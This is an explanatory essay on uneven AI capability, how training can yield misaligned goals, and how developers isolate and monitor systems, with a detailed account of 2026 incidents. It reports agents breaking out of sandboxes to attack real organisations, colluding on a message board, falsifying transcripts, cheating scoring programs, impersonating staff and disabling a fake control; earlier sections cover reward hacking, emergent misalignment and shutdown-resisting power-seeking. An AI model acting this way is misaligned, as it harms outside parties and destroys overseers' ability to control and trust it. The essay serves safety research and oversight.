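GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics, yet scored 7.8% on puzzle games that untrained members of the public can play. People in the field call such uneven ability "jagged". Some of the unevenness comes from the tests, as Sol's memory settings show, but not all of it.

A mathematics problem usually states everything the solver needs to know, and a computer can often check the answer. Office work usually depends on unstated knowledge. An experienced employee remembers what a client objected to last spring and knows which official procedures everyone ignores. The AAAI's panel of researchers concluded that AI systems could not learn continuously and lacked the structured memory of past events that people have. The panel's chapter on AI with a physical body adds that text leaves out much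 of the everyday knowledge that writers assume readers share.

The date of AGI depends on which abilities its definition includes, because abilities improve unevenly. Computers overtook people at arithmetic decades before they did at chess. If AGI must do every task, as the definition of high-level machine intelligence requires, it arrives only when the last ability reaches human level. By then most other abilities could be far above human level, so there may never be a system whose abilities resemble those of an ordinary person. If AGI only has to do most tasks, it arrives earlier, and the date depends on how one counts tasks.

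Brockman said in early 2026 that he was "basically 70 to 80% there" on AGI. That figure is hard to interpret because the rest could take longer than everything before it. He expects AGI within a couple of years, and expects it to be jagged, or uneven in ability, but able to handle almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. As evidence, he describes an engineer who couldn't get one model to do difficult systems programming, then gave the next version a design document and watched it build, measure and improve the program. Marcus offers anecdotes of failure, such as models that mislabel the parts of an elephant or draw five hands when asked for three. Tracking a model's worst results across many ordinary jobs would be better evidence than anecdotes, and better than an average, which can rise while a weakness persists.

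### Gradual improvement or a sudden jump?

Scaling laws predict a model's loss, its average error when it predicts text. In a common form, with *C* for computing power:

loss = floor + *a* × *C*^(−*b*)

The floor is error that no amount of computing power removes. Researchers estimate *a* and *b* from smaller models. Each doubling of *C* cuts the error above the floor by the same fraction. If each doubling cuts it by 5%, ten doublings cut it by 40%. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that effective computing power grows about tenfold a year through better chips (1.5 times), higher spending (2.5 times) and more efficient algorithms (3 times). At that rate, ten doublings take about three years.

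A forecast of the loss is much less useful for predicting what the model will be able to do. The loss is an average over a huge number of guesses, most of them about ordinary text. If a skill affects one guess in a million, a model could go from hopeless to excellent at it with no visible change in the average.

Long tasks can also make steady improvement look like a sudden new ability. Suppose a job has 50 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes the job about once in 200 attempts (0.9^50). At 99%, it finishes about three times in five. Someone who measured only finished jobs would see this jump but not the gradual improvement in accuracy per step. Real agents can catch some of their mistakes, which makes the change less abrupt.

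A scaling law for text prediction doesn't account for reinforcement learning or the harness, which also change what a model can do. Astra's weights were the same in both of ARC Prize's harnesses. Genewein and colleagues note that simple scaling laws sometimes break down, so even predictions of loss are reliable only within limits.

ARC Prize calls Astra a "step-function change", and OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt praising a "meaningful step change". But ARC Prize noticed that once a leading model figures out how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. A moderate improvement at figuring out rules could therefore raise the score greatly. Testing each skill regularly during training would help show whether the skills improve suddenly or only the scores do.

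The feedback loop in AI research is the main reason to expect a real jump. In the AXRP interview, before his later revisions, Lifland gave a median of two years between the automated coder and superintelligence, with about a 20% chance of ten years or more. *AI 2027* had allowed about one year for the same step. A patchwork could also improve suddenly without a new model if somebody introduced better software for dividing up the work.

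Genewein and colleagues think a series of large changes may be more realistic than one big step. They estimate that the computing cost of a given AI task falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 million today would cost about $1,000 in five years. An ability could therefore appear suddenly inside a company and still take years to spread.

### What a developer would have to isolate and test

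If AGI is a scaled-up language model, testers can read at least some of the reasoning it writes down. A system built to LeCun's design would plan in abstract representations instead of words, so testers would have to rely more on its behaviour or find a way to interpret those representations. If it also learned by controlling robots, its developer would have to isolate the robots as well as the software.

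Developers should test a model with the best memory and tools they can build, because harnesses affect how capable the model is and users may build one just as good. A test like ARC Prize's standard one would have made Astra look much less capable than it was. Changing the harness after release can matter as much as changing the model, so developers would need to repeat their tests after a harness change. They also have to isolate stored notes and memory, which can carry information from one session to the next.

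Because a model's abilities are uneven, its average score is a poor measure of how dangerous it is, and each dangerous ability needs its own test. If abilities can appear suddenly, those tests should start during training and measure the separate steps of a dangerous task. In the 50-step example, a model might almost never finish the task, but the next version could finish it most of the time. Testers should also spend heavily on some attempts, since many more people may soon be able to afford an attack that costs $1 million in computing today.

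Tomašev and colleagues propose isolating the whole market in which groups of agents trade and cooperate. They would keep it apart from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure, supply outside data through approved channels, and have people check the agents' outputs before they affect the real world. A developer could do this with its own agents. But a patchwork could also form among agents from dozens of companies. Each agent might have passed its own developer's tests, but no single company could sandbox the whole system.

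## Why can't developers tell in advance how a system will behave?

Even a developer that knew exactly what form its system would take couldn't be sure how it would behave. Training rewards a model for its outputs, and many different motives can produce the same outputs. The motives come apart only in a new situation where they call for different actions, and the system may not meet that situation until after its release. ("Motive" and "goal" are shorthand for whatever in the weights makes a model favour some outcomes over others. They don't imply that it has feelings.)

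### The agent that learned to go right

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play it. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level, the coin was at the far right. The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the right-hand end of the level.

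More practice on the same levels would not have helped. An agent that looks for the coin and an agent that just goes right both earn 10 points in a training level. The training software responds only to the points, so it does not favour either agent. The agent probably learned to go right because that was easier.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, and they distinguish it from incompetence by asking whether an agent's moves are more probable if it is pursuing some goal or if it is pursuing none. If the agent scores badly but its moves fit a goal, it has kept its skills and is using them for the wrong purpose. Such an agent can do much more damage than the accidents an incompetent one can cause.

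Scores can hide the problem by looking like partial success. In *CoinRun* (2023), which repeats the experiment, the agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, but a program that chose at random among three ways of moving right got it in 55.50%.

The remedy is simple once somebody knows what went wrong. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels, the agent became much better at going for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that scattering the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to learn to find them anywhere. But a developer has to suspect that position matters before varying it. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, which showed that it had learned to follow colour more than shape.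 Its training score could not have revealed this. A language model's training data have far more features than colour and position, and nobody can vary them all.

### Narrow training, broad effects

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, by training it further on a small set of 6,000 examples. Each example was a request for code, answered with code that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. As expected, the new model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For instance, it praised Nazi ideology and claimed that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The figure for the newer GPT-4.1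 was about 50%.

Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. Training on secure code did not cause it, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user in each example had asked for flaws, such as for a lesson on security. They therefore suspect that it depends on the intention the examples imply. As in CoinRun, the training data fit two explanations. Either "write insecure code" or "be an assistant that harms its users" would explain all 6,000 answers, and developers can find out which one the model learned only by asking it about other subjects.

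Even those questions can fail to reveal the problem. Some models that had seemed unaffected gave misaligned answers when the researchers asked them to reply in Python code, a format that resembled their training data. Betley and colleagues also cite other researchers' work in which training on bad medical, risky financial or reckless sports advice had similar effects, with misalignment rates of up to 40%.

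Checking the training data doesn't always reveal how a model will behave either. In an experiment reported in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a misaligned model generated sequences of numbers, and a filter removed any sequence containing numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A second model trained on the remaining sequences could still become misaligned. The effect depends on the two models having the same or a closely matched starting point, but companies often train a model on the output of a related one.

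Later studies have found emergent misalignment to be less stable than it first appeared. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to remove it almost at once, though the speed depended partly on the length of the answers. When the researchers controlled for length, the models could switch repeatedly between misaligned and aligned behaviour. The researchers conclude that some of the reported effect may come from quirks of the data and the tests.

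A developer who knew that 20% of a model's answers would be misaligned would still not know whether to expect lies, dangerous advice or something else. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tracked eight kinds of bad behaviour in eight models, using 13 sets of training examples. Models with similar overall rates of misalignment often misbehaved in very different ways. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) investigates whether the spread of misalignment can be predicted from how similarly the original model represents different prompts. If that works reliably, developers could estimate the side effects of a training set before using it.

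### When cheating spreads

A developer can also teach a model bad behaviour without giving it any bad examples. During reinforcement learning, models sometimes learn to cheat the program that scores them, which is called reward hacking. In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to do this on the company's coding tasks also misbehaved on unrelated tests.

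Anthropic's models and training tasks are not public, so Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the experiment with open models for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. They reported the results in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. In one version, they trained each model on about 70,000 invented articles and other documents that described ways to cheat, then had it practise on programming problems where those tricks worked. Both sizes of the Olmo model learned to cheat. The table shows how they then behaved on other tests, including one where they could frame a colleague and one where they could disrupt monitoring.

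| Model and run | Overall misalignment | Framed a colleague | Disrupted monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, run 1 | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, run 2 | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

The two training runs of each model used the same recipe with different random numbers. The smaller model framed a colleague 65% of the time after the first run and 39% after the second, so a developer that has trained a model once can't be sure how a second copy will behave.

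Two of OpenAI's open models did not learn to cheat from the documents alone. When Golechha and colleagues also described the tricks in the instructions, all four models learned to cheat, but the largest became less misaligned overall. The smaller Olmo model also became slightly more misaligned when trained on the same problems with the tricks disabled, so cheating may not explain all of its bad behaviour.

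### Would almost any goal lead to a search for power?

The CoinRun agent's mistake was harmless because all it could do was run to the right. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a sufficiently capable system would be dangerous with almost any goal, and Nick Bostrom developed the argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It runs as follows:

1. The system has a goal for how the world should be and can plan to achieve it.
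2. For most such goals, more money, computing power and information make success more likely.
3. If people switch the system off or change its goal, success becomes less likely.
4. The system therefore has a reason to gather resources and to resist shutdown, whatever its goal is.

A system might avoid shutdown under almost any goal, even if it doesn't hate people or fear death. Suppose an agent can accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If its goal ranks the four outcomes at random, there is a 75% chance that its favourite requires staying on. If staying on offers 99 outcomes instead of three, the chance rises to 99%. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a more general version of this result in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021).

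The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow reached a weaker conclusion in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He also considered agents with random desires, and found that they tend to leave less to chance, protect their desires from change and keep more choices open for later. But he found no general tendency towards the other behaviours on Bostrom's list, which include self-preservation and gathering resources. The calculation with four outcomes gives a stronger result partly because it treats everything that could happen after shutdown as one outcome, even though an agent might care a great deal about what happens then.

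Companies reward agents for finishing long, difficult projects, and extra computing power or wider access often helps with those. Training may therefore produce goals that favour gaining resources even if goals picked at random don't, which is the best reply to Gallow. But companies also reward agents for following instructions and staying within limits. Either kind of reward could have more influence on an agent's goals, and as CoinRun shows, good results in training don't reveal which one did.

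The argument also depends on the system caring about outcomes. A system that cared only about how it acted, such as answering each question honestly and then stopping, would gain little from power. Defenders correctly reply that even a modest task can give a system a reason to avoid shutdown, since it can't finish the task once it is off. But other reasons can outweigh that one. Taking resources by force or deceit risks discovery and punishment, so a system no stronger than the people and institutions around it may do better by asking for them. The argument is therefore more convincing for more capable systems.

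Bostrom argues that an intelligent system could pursue almost any goal, though some critics doubt that a truly intelligent system would keep pursuing a foolish one. He defines intelligence as skill at finding means to an end, and a system could have that skill whatever its end. A chess program, for example, can play brilliantly without assessing whether chess is worthwhile.

### Or will systems fail like a "hot mess"?

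Betley and colleagues describe the harmful behaviour in their experiments as diffuse and not directed at any goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, argue that failures of advanced AI may often be like this, more like industrial accidents than plots. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one attempt to the next. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a bias of 3 and no variance, so its squared error is 9. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half has no bias, because its average is 10, but its variance is 9. Both models have the same average squared error, but only the first makes the same mistake every time. Hägele and colleagues call variance's share of the error "error-incoherence",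 which is 0% for the first model and 100% for the second.

Researchers measured what share of models' error came from variance. They tested models from 2025, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The tasks included science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger this share was. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were more incoherent, though about as accurate.

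Larger models weren't consistently more coherent. As models in the Qwen3 family grew, they became more coherent on easy questions and somewhat less so on the hardest, though the decline was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curve. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to move towards it steadily.

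Averaging 32 answers should cut the variance to about 1/32 of that of a single answer, but an agent can't average actions such as sending an email.

The main criticism is that error-incoherence is a poor indicator of danger. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* points out that a broken model that always gives the same answer counts as perfectly coherent, and that a model with a small bias and a larger variance counts as very incoherent but could still pursue a harmful goal. Long reasoning may also produce more varied answers simply because some questions have several answers that look plausible after enough thought.

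On software tests, which a program either passes or fails, the measure rates a model as more incoherent the more often it passes. If a model passes a test in a fraction *p* of its attempts, its error is 1 − *p*, of which (1 − *p*)² is bias and *p*(1 − *p*) is variance, so variance's share of the error is *p*. A model that sabotaged one attempt in ten and passed the other nine would count as 90% incoherent, even if it planned each act of sabotage carefully. The measure shows whether a model fails the same way every time, but not whether it fails on purpose.

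Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their prediction may not hold if developers reward the wrong thing. Better training then makes a model pursue it more reliably, and bias could account for most of the error. They don't think this happened on their tasks, but it did in the reward-hacking experiments, where the scoring program rewarded cheating.

### Conflicting tests of Astra

OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and better at staying within its authorised scope. In one OpenAI test, Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did, according to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket. Socket criticises OpenAI for leaving less flattering independent results out of its launch announcement.

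In September 2026, AISI published results from simulations that tested a pre-release version of Astra. Without being asked, the model attacked simulated targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol, according to TNW's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). AISI had switched off OpenAI's classifiers for detecting cyber abuse, so the figure does not show how often the public version would do this.

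AISI's figures count completed attacks, and Astra is much better at hacking, so its higher figure doesn't necessarily mean it was more likely to attempt an attack. If both models had attempted attacks in 40% of runs, success rates of about 73% for Astra and 16% for Sol would have produced their results of 29.2% and 6.3%. But even if two models attempt attacks equally often, the more capable one does more harm. The two sets of tests also put the models in different situations, and a model can behave perfectly in one situation and badly in another.

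By the measure in *The Hot Mess of AI*, 71% of Astra's error in AISI's simulations was incoherent, because it completed no such attack in 70.8% of runs. But completing an attack takes a series of steps toward the same end, so Astra could be quite purposeful within a run even though it was inconsistent between runs.

### Can automated researchers correct the failures?

Developers may not need to predict every failure if they can find and correct failures quickly. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, whose results Anthropic publicised in August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether AI could do much of this work. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten failures in small open models, including deception, flattery, power seeking and reward hacking. The agents read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes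 on one chip, checked the score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

A method's score was the share of the possible improvement it achieved. A model that goes from 40% to 91% on a test, for example, has closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score. For each failure, the researchers combined the scores from several tests using a geometric mean, which is zero if a method makes no progress on even one test. This stopped the agents from winning by improving on only one test. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

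The agents found useful methods for all ten failures. The best methods also worked on tests the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for human researchers. The 28 human researchers had experience in the field and up to eight hours to come up with an idea, but unlike the agents, they couldn't test and revise it. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of their advantage was luck.

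In a more realistic trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, close to the 72% scored by the released model, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training. The winning method needed only about 2,400 training examples. Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the score on that same audit, so 65% may overstate how well the early version would behave elsewhere.

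A monitor caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often by retraining the same method to get a higher score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues warn that an agent that tried harder to score well might evade the monitor. Claude models also did the research, checked for cheating and judged the audits, so they may share blind spots.

A bigger limitation is that the agents need a test to improve on. They can correct flattery because researchers already know how to measure it, but they have no test for a failure that nobody has thought of. Anthropic has already had this problem. After its models were involved in real security incidents in 2026, it wrote that its auditing before release had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. It found no single root cause, but it added tests for the behaviour it had missed. Chen and colleagues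 also did not check whether their corrections survive further reinforcement learning, which could teach a model new bad habits.

### Reading inside a model

A model's written reasoning is the easiest place to look for a hidden motive, but it can be misleading. Golechha and colleagues found models that appeared to work on a problem honestly in their reasoning and then cheated anyway. This happened more often when training penalised a model for drifting too far from its starting point. Because of Astra's test results, OpenAI stressed that audits need to examine more than a model's written reasoning.

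Interpretability researchers study a model's activations, the numbers its network computes as it processes text. In the simplest method, a probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers choose the weights using labelled examples, such as honest and dishonest answers, so that a high total indicates dishonesty. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that read activations to detect attempts at cyber abuse.

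Researchers can also change the activations and see what happens. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), by Andy Arditi and colleagues, found that many chat models stop refusing harmful requests when researchers remove one pattern from their activations. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation because it shows that the model uses the pattern. The automated researchers in the study by Chen and colleagues used this discovery when they trained models to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

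Two papers differ on whether developers could detect misalignment inside a model during training. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) traces the effect of training on insecure code to the erosion of internal structures that support good behaviour, which developers could monitor. But *An Emergent Mirage* found little evidence of a stable internal warning sign. The activations drifted back and forth whether the model was becoming more aligned or less.

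A probe can detect only what its makers trained it to detect, so a clean result doesn't rule out a motive they didn't consider. Finding a concept inside a model also doesn't show that the model acts on it. For example, a game-playing agent can register a coin on the screen and still run past it. The CoinRun agent had one part that estimated how well the game was going and another that chose its moves, and Langosco and colleagues found that the two had learned different goals. Someone who examined only the first part would have misjudged what the agent would do.

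## How do developers isolate a system, and did it hold in 2026?

In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) argued that prudent teams would test an AGI extensively before using it, but that testing a system at least as intelligent as a person might itself be unsafe. Companies ran into this problem in 2026, when agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google broke into the computers of real organisations during tests. The models involved fell well short of the stricter definitions of AGI.

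### The layers of isolation

Developers isolate a system in several layers so that one mistake doesn't expose everything. The weights need the strictest protection, because a thief could run a stolen copy without the developer's other safeguards. In 2024 the RAND Corporation published five security levels that rank defences by the attackers they should stop, from amateurs at level 1 to the most capable states at level 5.

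Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company cut the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights. It also set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, which makes it harder to send a copy of the weights outside. To staff this effort, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features for a while.

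A sandbox protects everything outside it from an agent's actions. The agent's commands run on an isolated virtual computer, so if the agent deletes every file it can reach, only the sandbox's files are lost. This protection relies on software that may have undiscovered flaws. Isolation also makes some work awkward, such as installing programs, which agents often need to do. Any connection that lets them do so is also a possible way out of the sandbox.

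Limits on network access protect other people's computers, but they make tests less realistic. Anthropic now asks outside testers to keep agents offline by default during cybersecurity tests, allow a connection only to the model, and store access keys where the agent can't reach them. AISI gave agents internet access in one set of tests because a human attacker would have it and the agents needed to download tools.

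A live monitor can stop an agent during a task, whereas a log only helps staff work out afterwards what the agent did. Anthropic's new monitor looks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it stops the action from taking effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Monitors use computing power and raise false alarms. Penalizing a model in training whenever a monitor flags it may also teach the model to evade the monitor instead of behaving better. Anthropic says it modified the version it uses in training to avoid this.

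The remaining layer controls who inside the company can use a new model and for what. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists dangerous use "within Anthropic itself" among the threats to prevent, and the company is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards than usual. A developer can start with a few users and closely watched projects, then allow more as it learns how the model behaves. Limiting access slows research and gives the developer fewer chances to find the model's faults.

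### The 2026 record

The table compares five cases. In the last one, the research company Trajectory Labs ran the tests, and the agents targeted the website of Epoch AI, the organisation behind the FrontierMath problems.

| Case | Intended limits | What went wrong | Scale | Began | Discovered | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | No internet, no contact between agents | Agents broke through the controls | About 700 agents in the attack | 11 July | 19 July | 21 July |
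| Anthropic, first three incidents | No internet | Faulty set-up, then reckless conduct | 6 runs, 3 organisations | April | 24 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | No internet | Same kind of fault | 1 run | January | August | September |
| AISI | Internet allowed, for the task only | Agents targeted outsiders | 10 of 122 runs | 25 July | 28 July | 4 August |
| Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI | From 23 October, a copy of the website | Agents got past repeated restrictions | About 40 agents on the first day | 20 October | 20 October | By 18 November |

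### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI's case is the most worrying because its agents broke through a sandbox that the company had tested. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was measuring how well several models could attack software, and that these models had fewer safeguards than the ones its customers use. Most of the agents behind the incident ran on an unreleased research model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone and offline.

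Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among those 198. Agents that were stuck improvised a message board, used it to share ways of cheating, and eventually attacked Hugging Face to look for clues about how the test was scored. They gained nothing from this. Most already had the answer they needed, but wrongly expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained it.

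Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research independently investigated the agents' behaviour and counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). During the main part of the attack, more than 90% of the agents active on the board quickly joined in, even though agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical. OpenAI found a few that refused. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Other agents later gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

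The problem lasted longer than the eight days between the attack and its discovery. Agents first got onto the internet without permission on 26 May, 54 days before the alert that led OpenAI to investigate. An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity in late May. In early July, the agents' activity crashed an internal service. The staff who repaired it didn't know about the message board, and OpenAI resumed testing. By 8 July, agents were back online and exchanging messages. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's alert.

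Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stresses the missed warnings, and IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) treats poor monitoring and governance as central. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security. These explanations are compatible, because better communication between teams might have ended the episode in May but would not have made the agents less prone to attack.

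OpenAI already had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it was not running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be generous, since OpenAI improved its monitoring with hindsight, and the next incident may look different.

The agents also tried to falsify the record of what they had done. Wijk and colleagues found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. In the cases they saw, the agents were trying to fool the scoring program, not people. But investigators rely on the same records, so developers need to keep logs where agents can't alter them.

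### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic's models could reach the internet without breaking out of their test environment. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the models' instructions described the tests as simulations with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the environment, had left internet access on. Anthropic began looking for such cases two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It found six runs, out of 141,006, in which a model had attacked a real organisation. Anthropic could at first reach only two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed the attack.

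The three models involved responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target. In all four of its runs it recognised that the company was real, but it carried on, and it reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real computers, including one at a security company. Early on, it noted that this would be a real attack if the internet were real, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation.
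- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

In July, Anthropic described these incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, mainly because the models had written that they were in a simulation, but it later revised that view. It restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript with clearer evidence that the internet was real. Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater risk of harm but usually kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the original evidence without the preceding context were much more likely to read it as coming from a real system. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning. The research model's decision to stop also looks less reassuring now, because that model kept attacking in most of the reruns.

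The January incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, shows how hard such cases are to find even when a company is looking for them. Anthropic's first search relied on an AI agent and missed a set of transcripts. Staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

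The office of US Representative Casar published a letter to Anthropic questioning whether the company would have caught the incidents without OpenAI's disclosure. The question is fair, since the earliest of the first three incidents had gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic says it monitored some high-risk tests live, but it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

### AISI's 122 runs

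AISI's case is stronger evidence about the agents' conduct because AISI gave them internet access deliberately. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge by seven models, with the developers' misuse filters switched off. AISI identified 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%).

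In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure a volunteer maintainer, who rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because people were alert, rather than because of a technical barrier.

Errors in the instructions made some runs look impossible to complete by permitted means. This explains only part of the behaviour, because some agents went beyond their task even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly. AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because it was not clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction.

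AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on the third day after the behaviour began, and staff stopped every run within about an hour of the alert. AISI had no monitor designed to watch the test itself. It admits it had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that decision quickly enough as the models improved.

### Other cases, and a test that kept failing

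Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* reported a similar case at Meta and asked how an ordinary business would notice an escaping agent if specialists took days to do so. On 21 September, *Google's Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI testing* (Collins, 2026) reported Google's disclosure that its agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked three companies. Irregular had now been involved in tests that went wrong for both Anthropic and Google.

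People outside the AI companies found some of the evidence. In June a moderator of a public wiki discovered messages between AI agents, and when the moderator began deleting them, the agents created backup pages, according to SiliconANGLE. OpenAI employees later visited the site. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agents made failed hacking attempts on Canada’s national archive* that the research group Transluce traced failed attacks on Library and Archives Canada to AI agents. The attacks happened in May and June and became public in October. The Canadian authorities saw no breach, and OpenAI said it was reviewing the matter.

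Trajectory Labs' October tests matter because testers had already had months of warning. The company asked agents to find the official answers to FrontierMath problems that didn't exist and repeatedly told them never to give up. It identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, though Epoch AI hasn't independently confirmed this. The model's built-in protections were on, unlike in the summer's cybersecurity tests, according to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*.

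Epoch AI noticed the agents and opened a channel for them to write to its staff. In three hours, the agents sent 487 messages, including some that impersonated Epoch AI employees, and made 36,411 requests to a decoy. The next morning, Trajectory Labs told Epoch AI what had happened, and the two organisations agreed to continue with a copy of the website. Some agents identified it as a copy and got back to the real site. Trajectory Labs added restrictions, but agents got past those too.

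Epoch AI then consented to further tests on its real site. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* states that no private data was accessed. In final tests without any network connection, agents tried to turn off a fake control that appeared to block their access, and succeeded in all three complete runs. Turning it off didn't let them escape, but their behaviour hadn't improved. Trajectory Labs suspended all its tests on 2 November, according to Geekweek's *Niewinny asystent?*. It now recommends strict isolation even for tests unrelated to cybersecurity, as Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini* reports.

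Internal use can also go wrong. In late November Zvi relayed one user's account of an OpenAI agent that took over a small company's group of agents, froze the lead agent and locked a co-founder out of his main way of controlling them. This is a single anecdote from someone involved, so it is weak evidence of how often such things happen.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

OpenAI isolated the weights of its research model and paused some training while it strengthened its controls. It is moving risky work into more isolated sandboxes and has redesigned its network so that one compromised component should not be enough to give an agent internet access. It also continuously uses its own models to attack these barriers. It now requires monitoring of the reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they train or take tests with tools. For models in Astra's class, the rule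 covers all use with tools.

OpenAI also clarified who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That is a quick response for people, but agents can do a lot in that time. Between 8 and 13 July, they posted an average of about 280 messages and files to the improvised board every half-hour. OpenAI eventually aims to make shutdown automatic in severe cases.

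Anthropic concluded that it had been relying largely on a single layer, the configuration of the test environment. It added its live monitor and moved its high-risk cybersecurity tests to stronger sandboxes. A review of recent internal tests found no case in which a model had broken through a sandbox to reach off-limits resources outside it. The review did find that models had used faulty settings, but without compromising any outside system.

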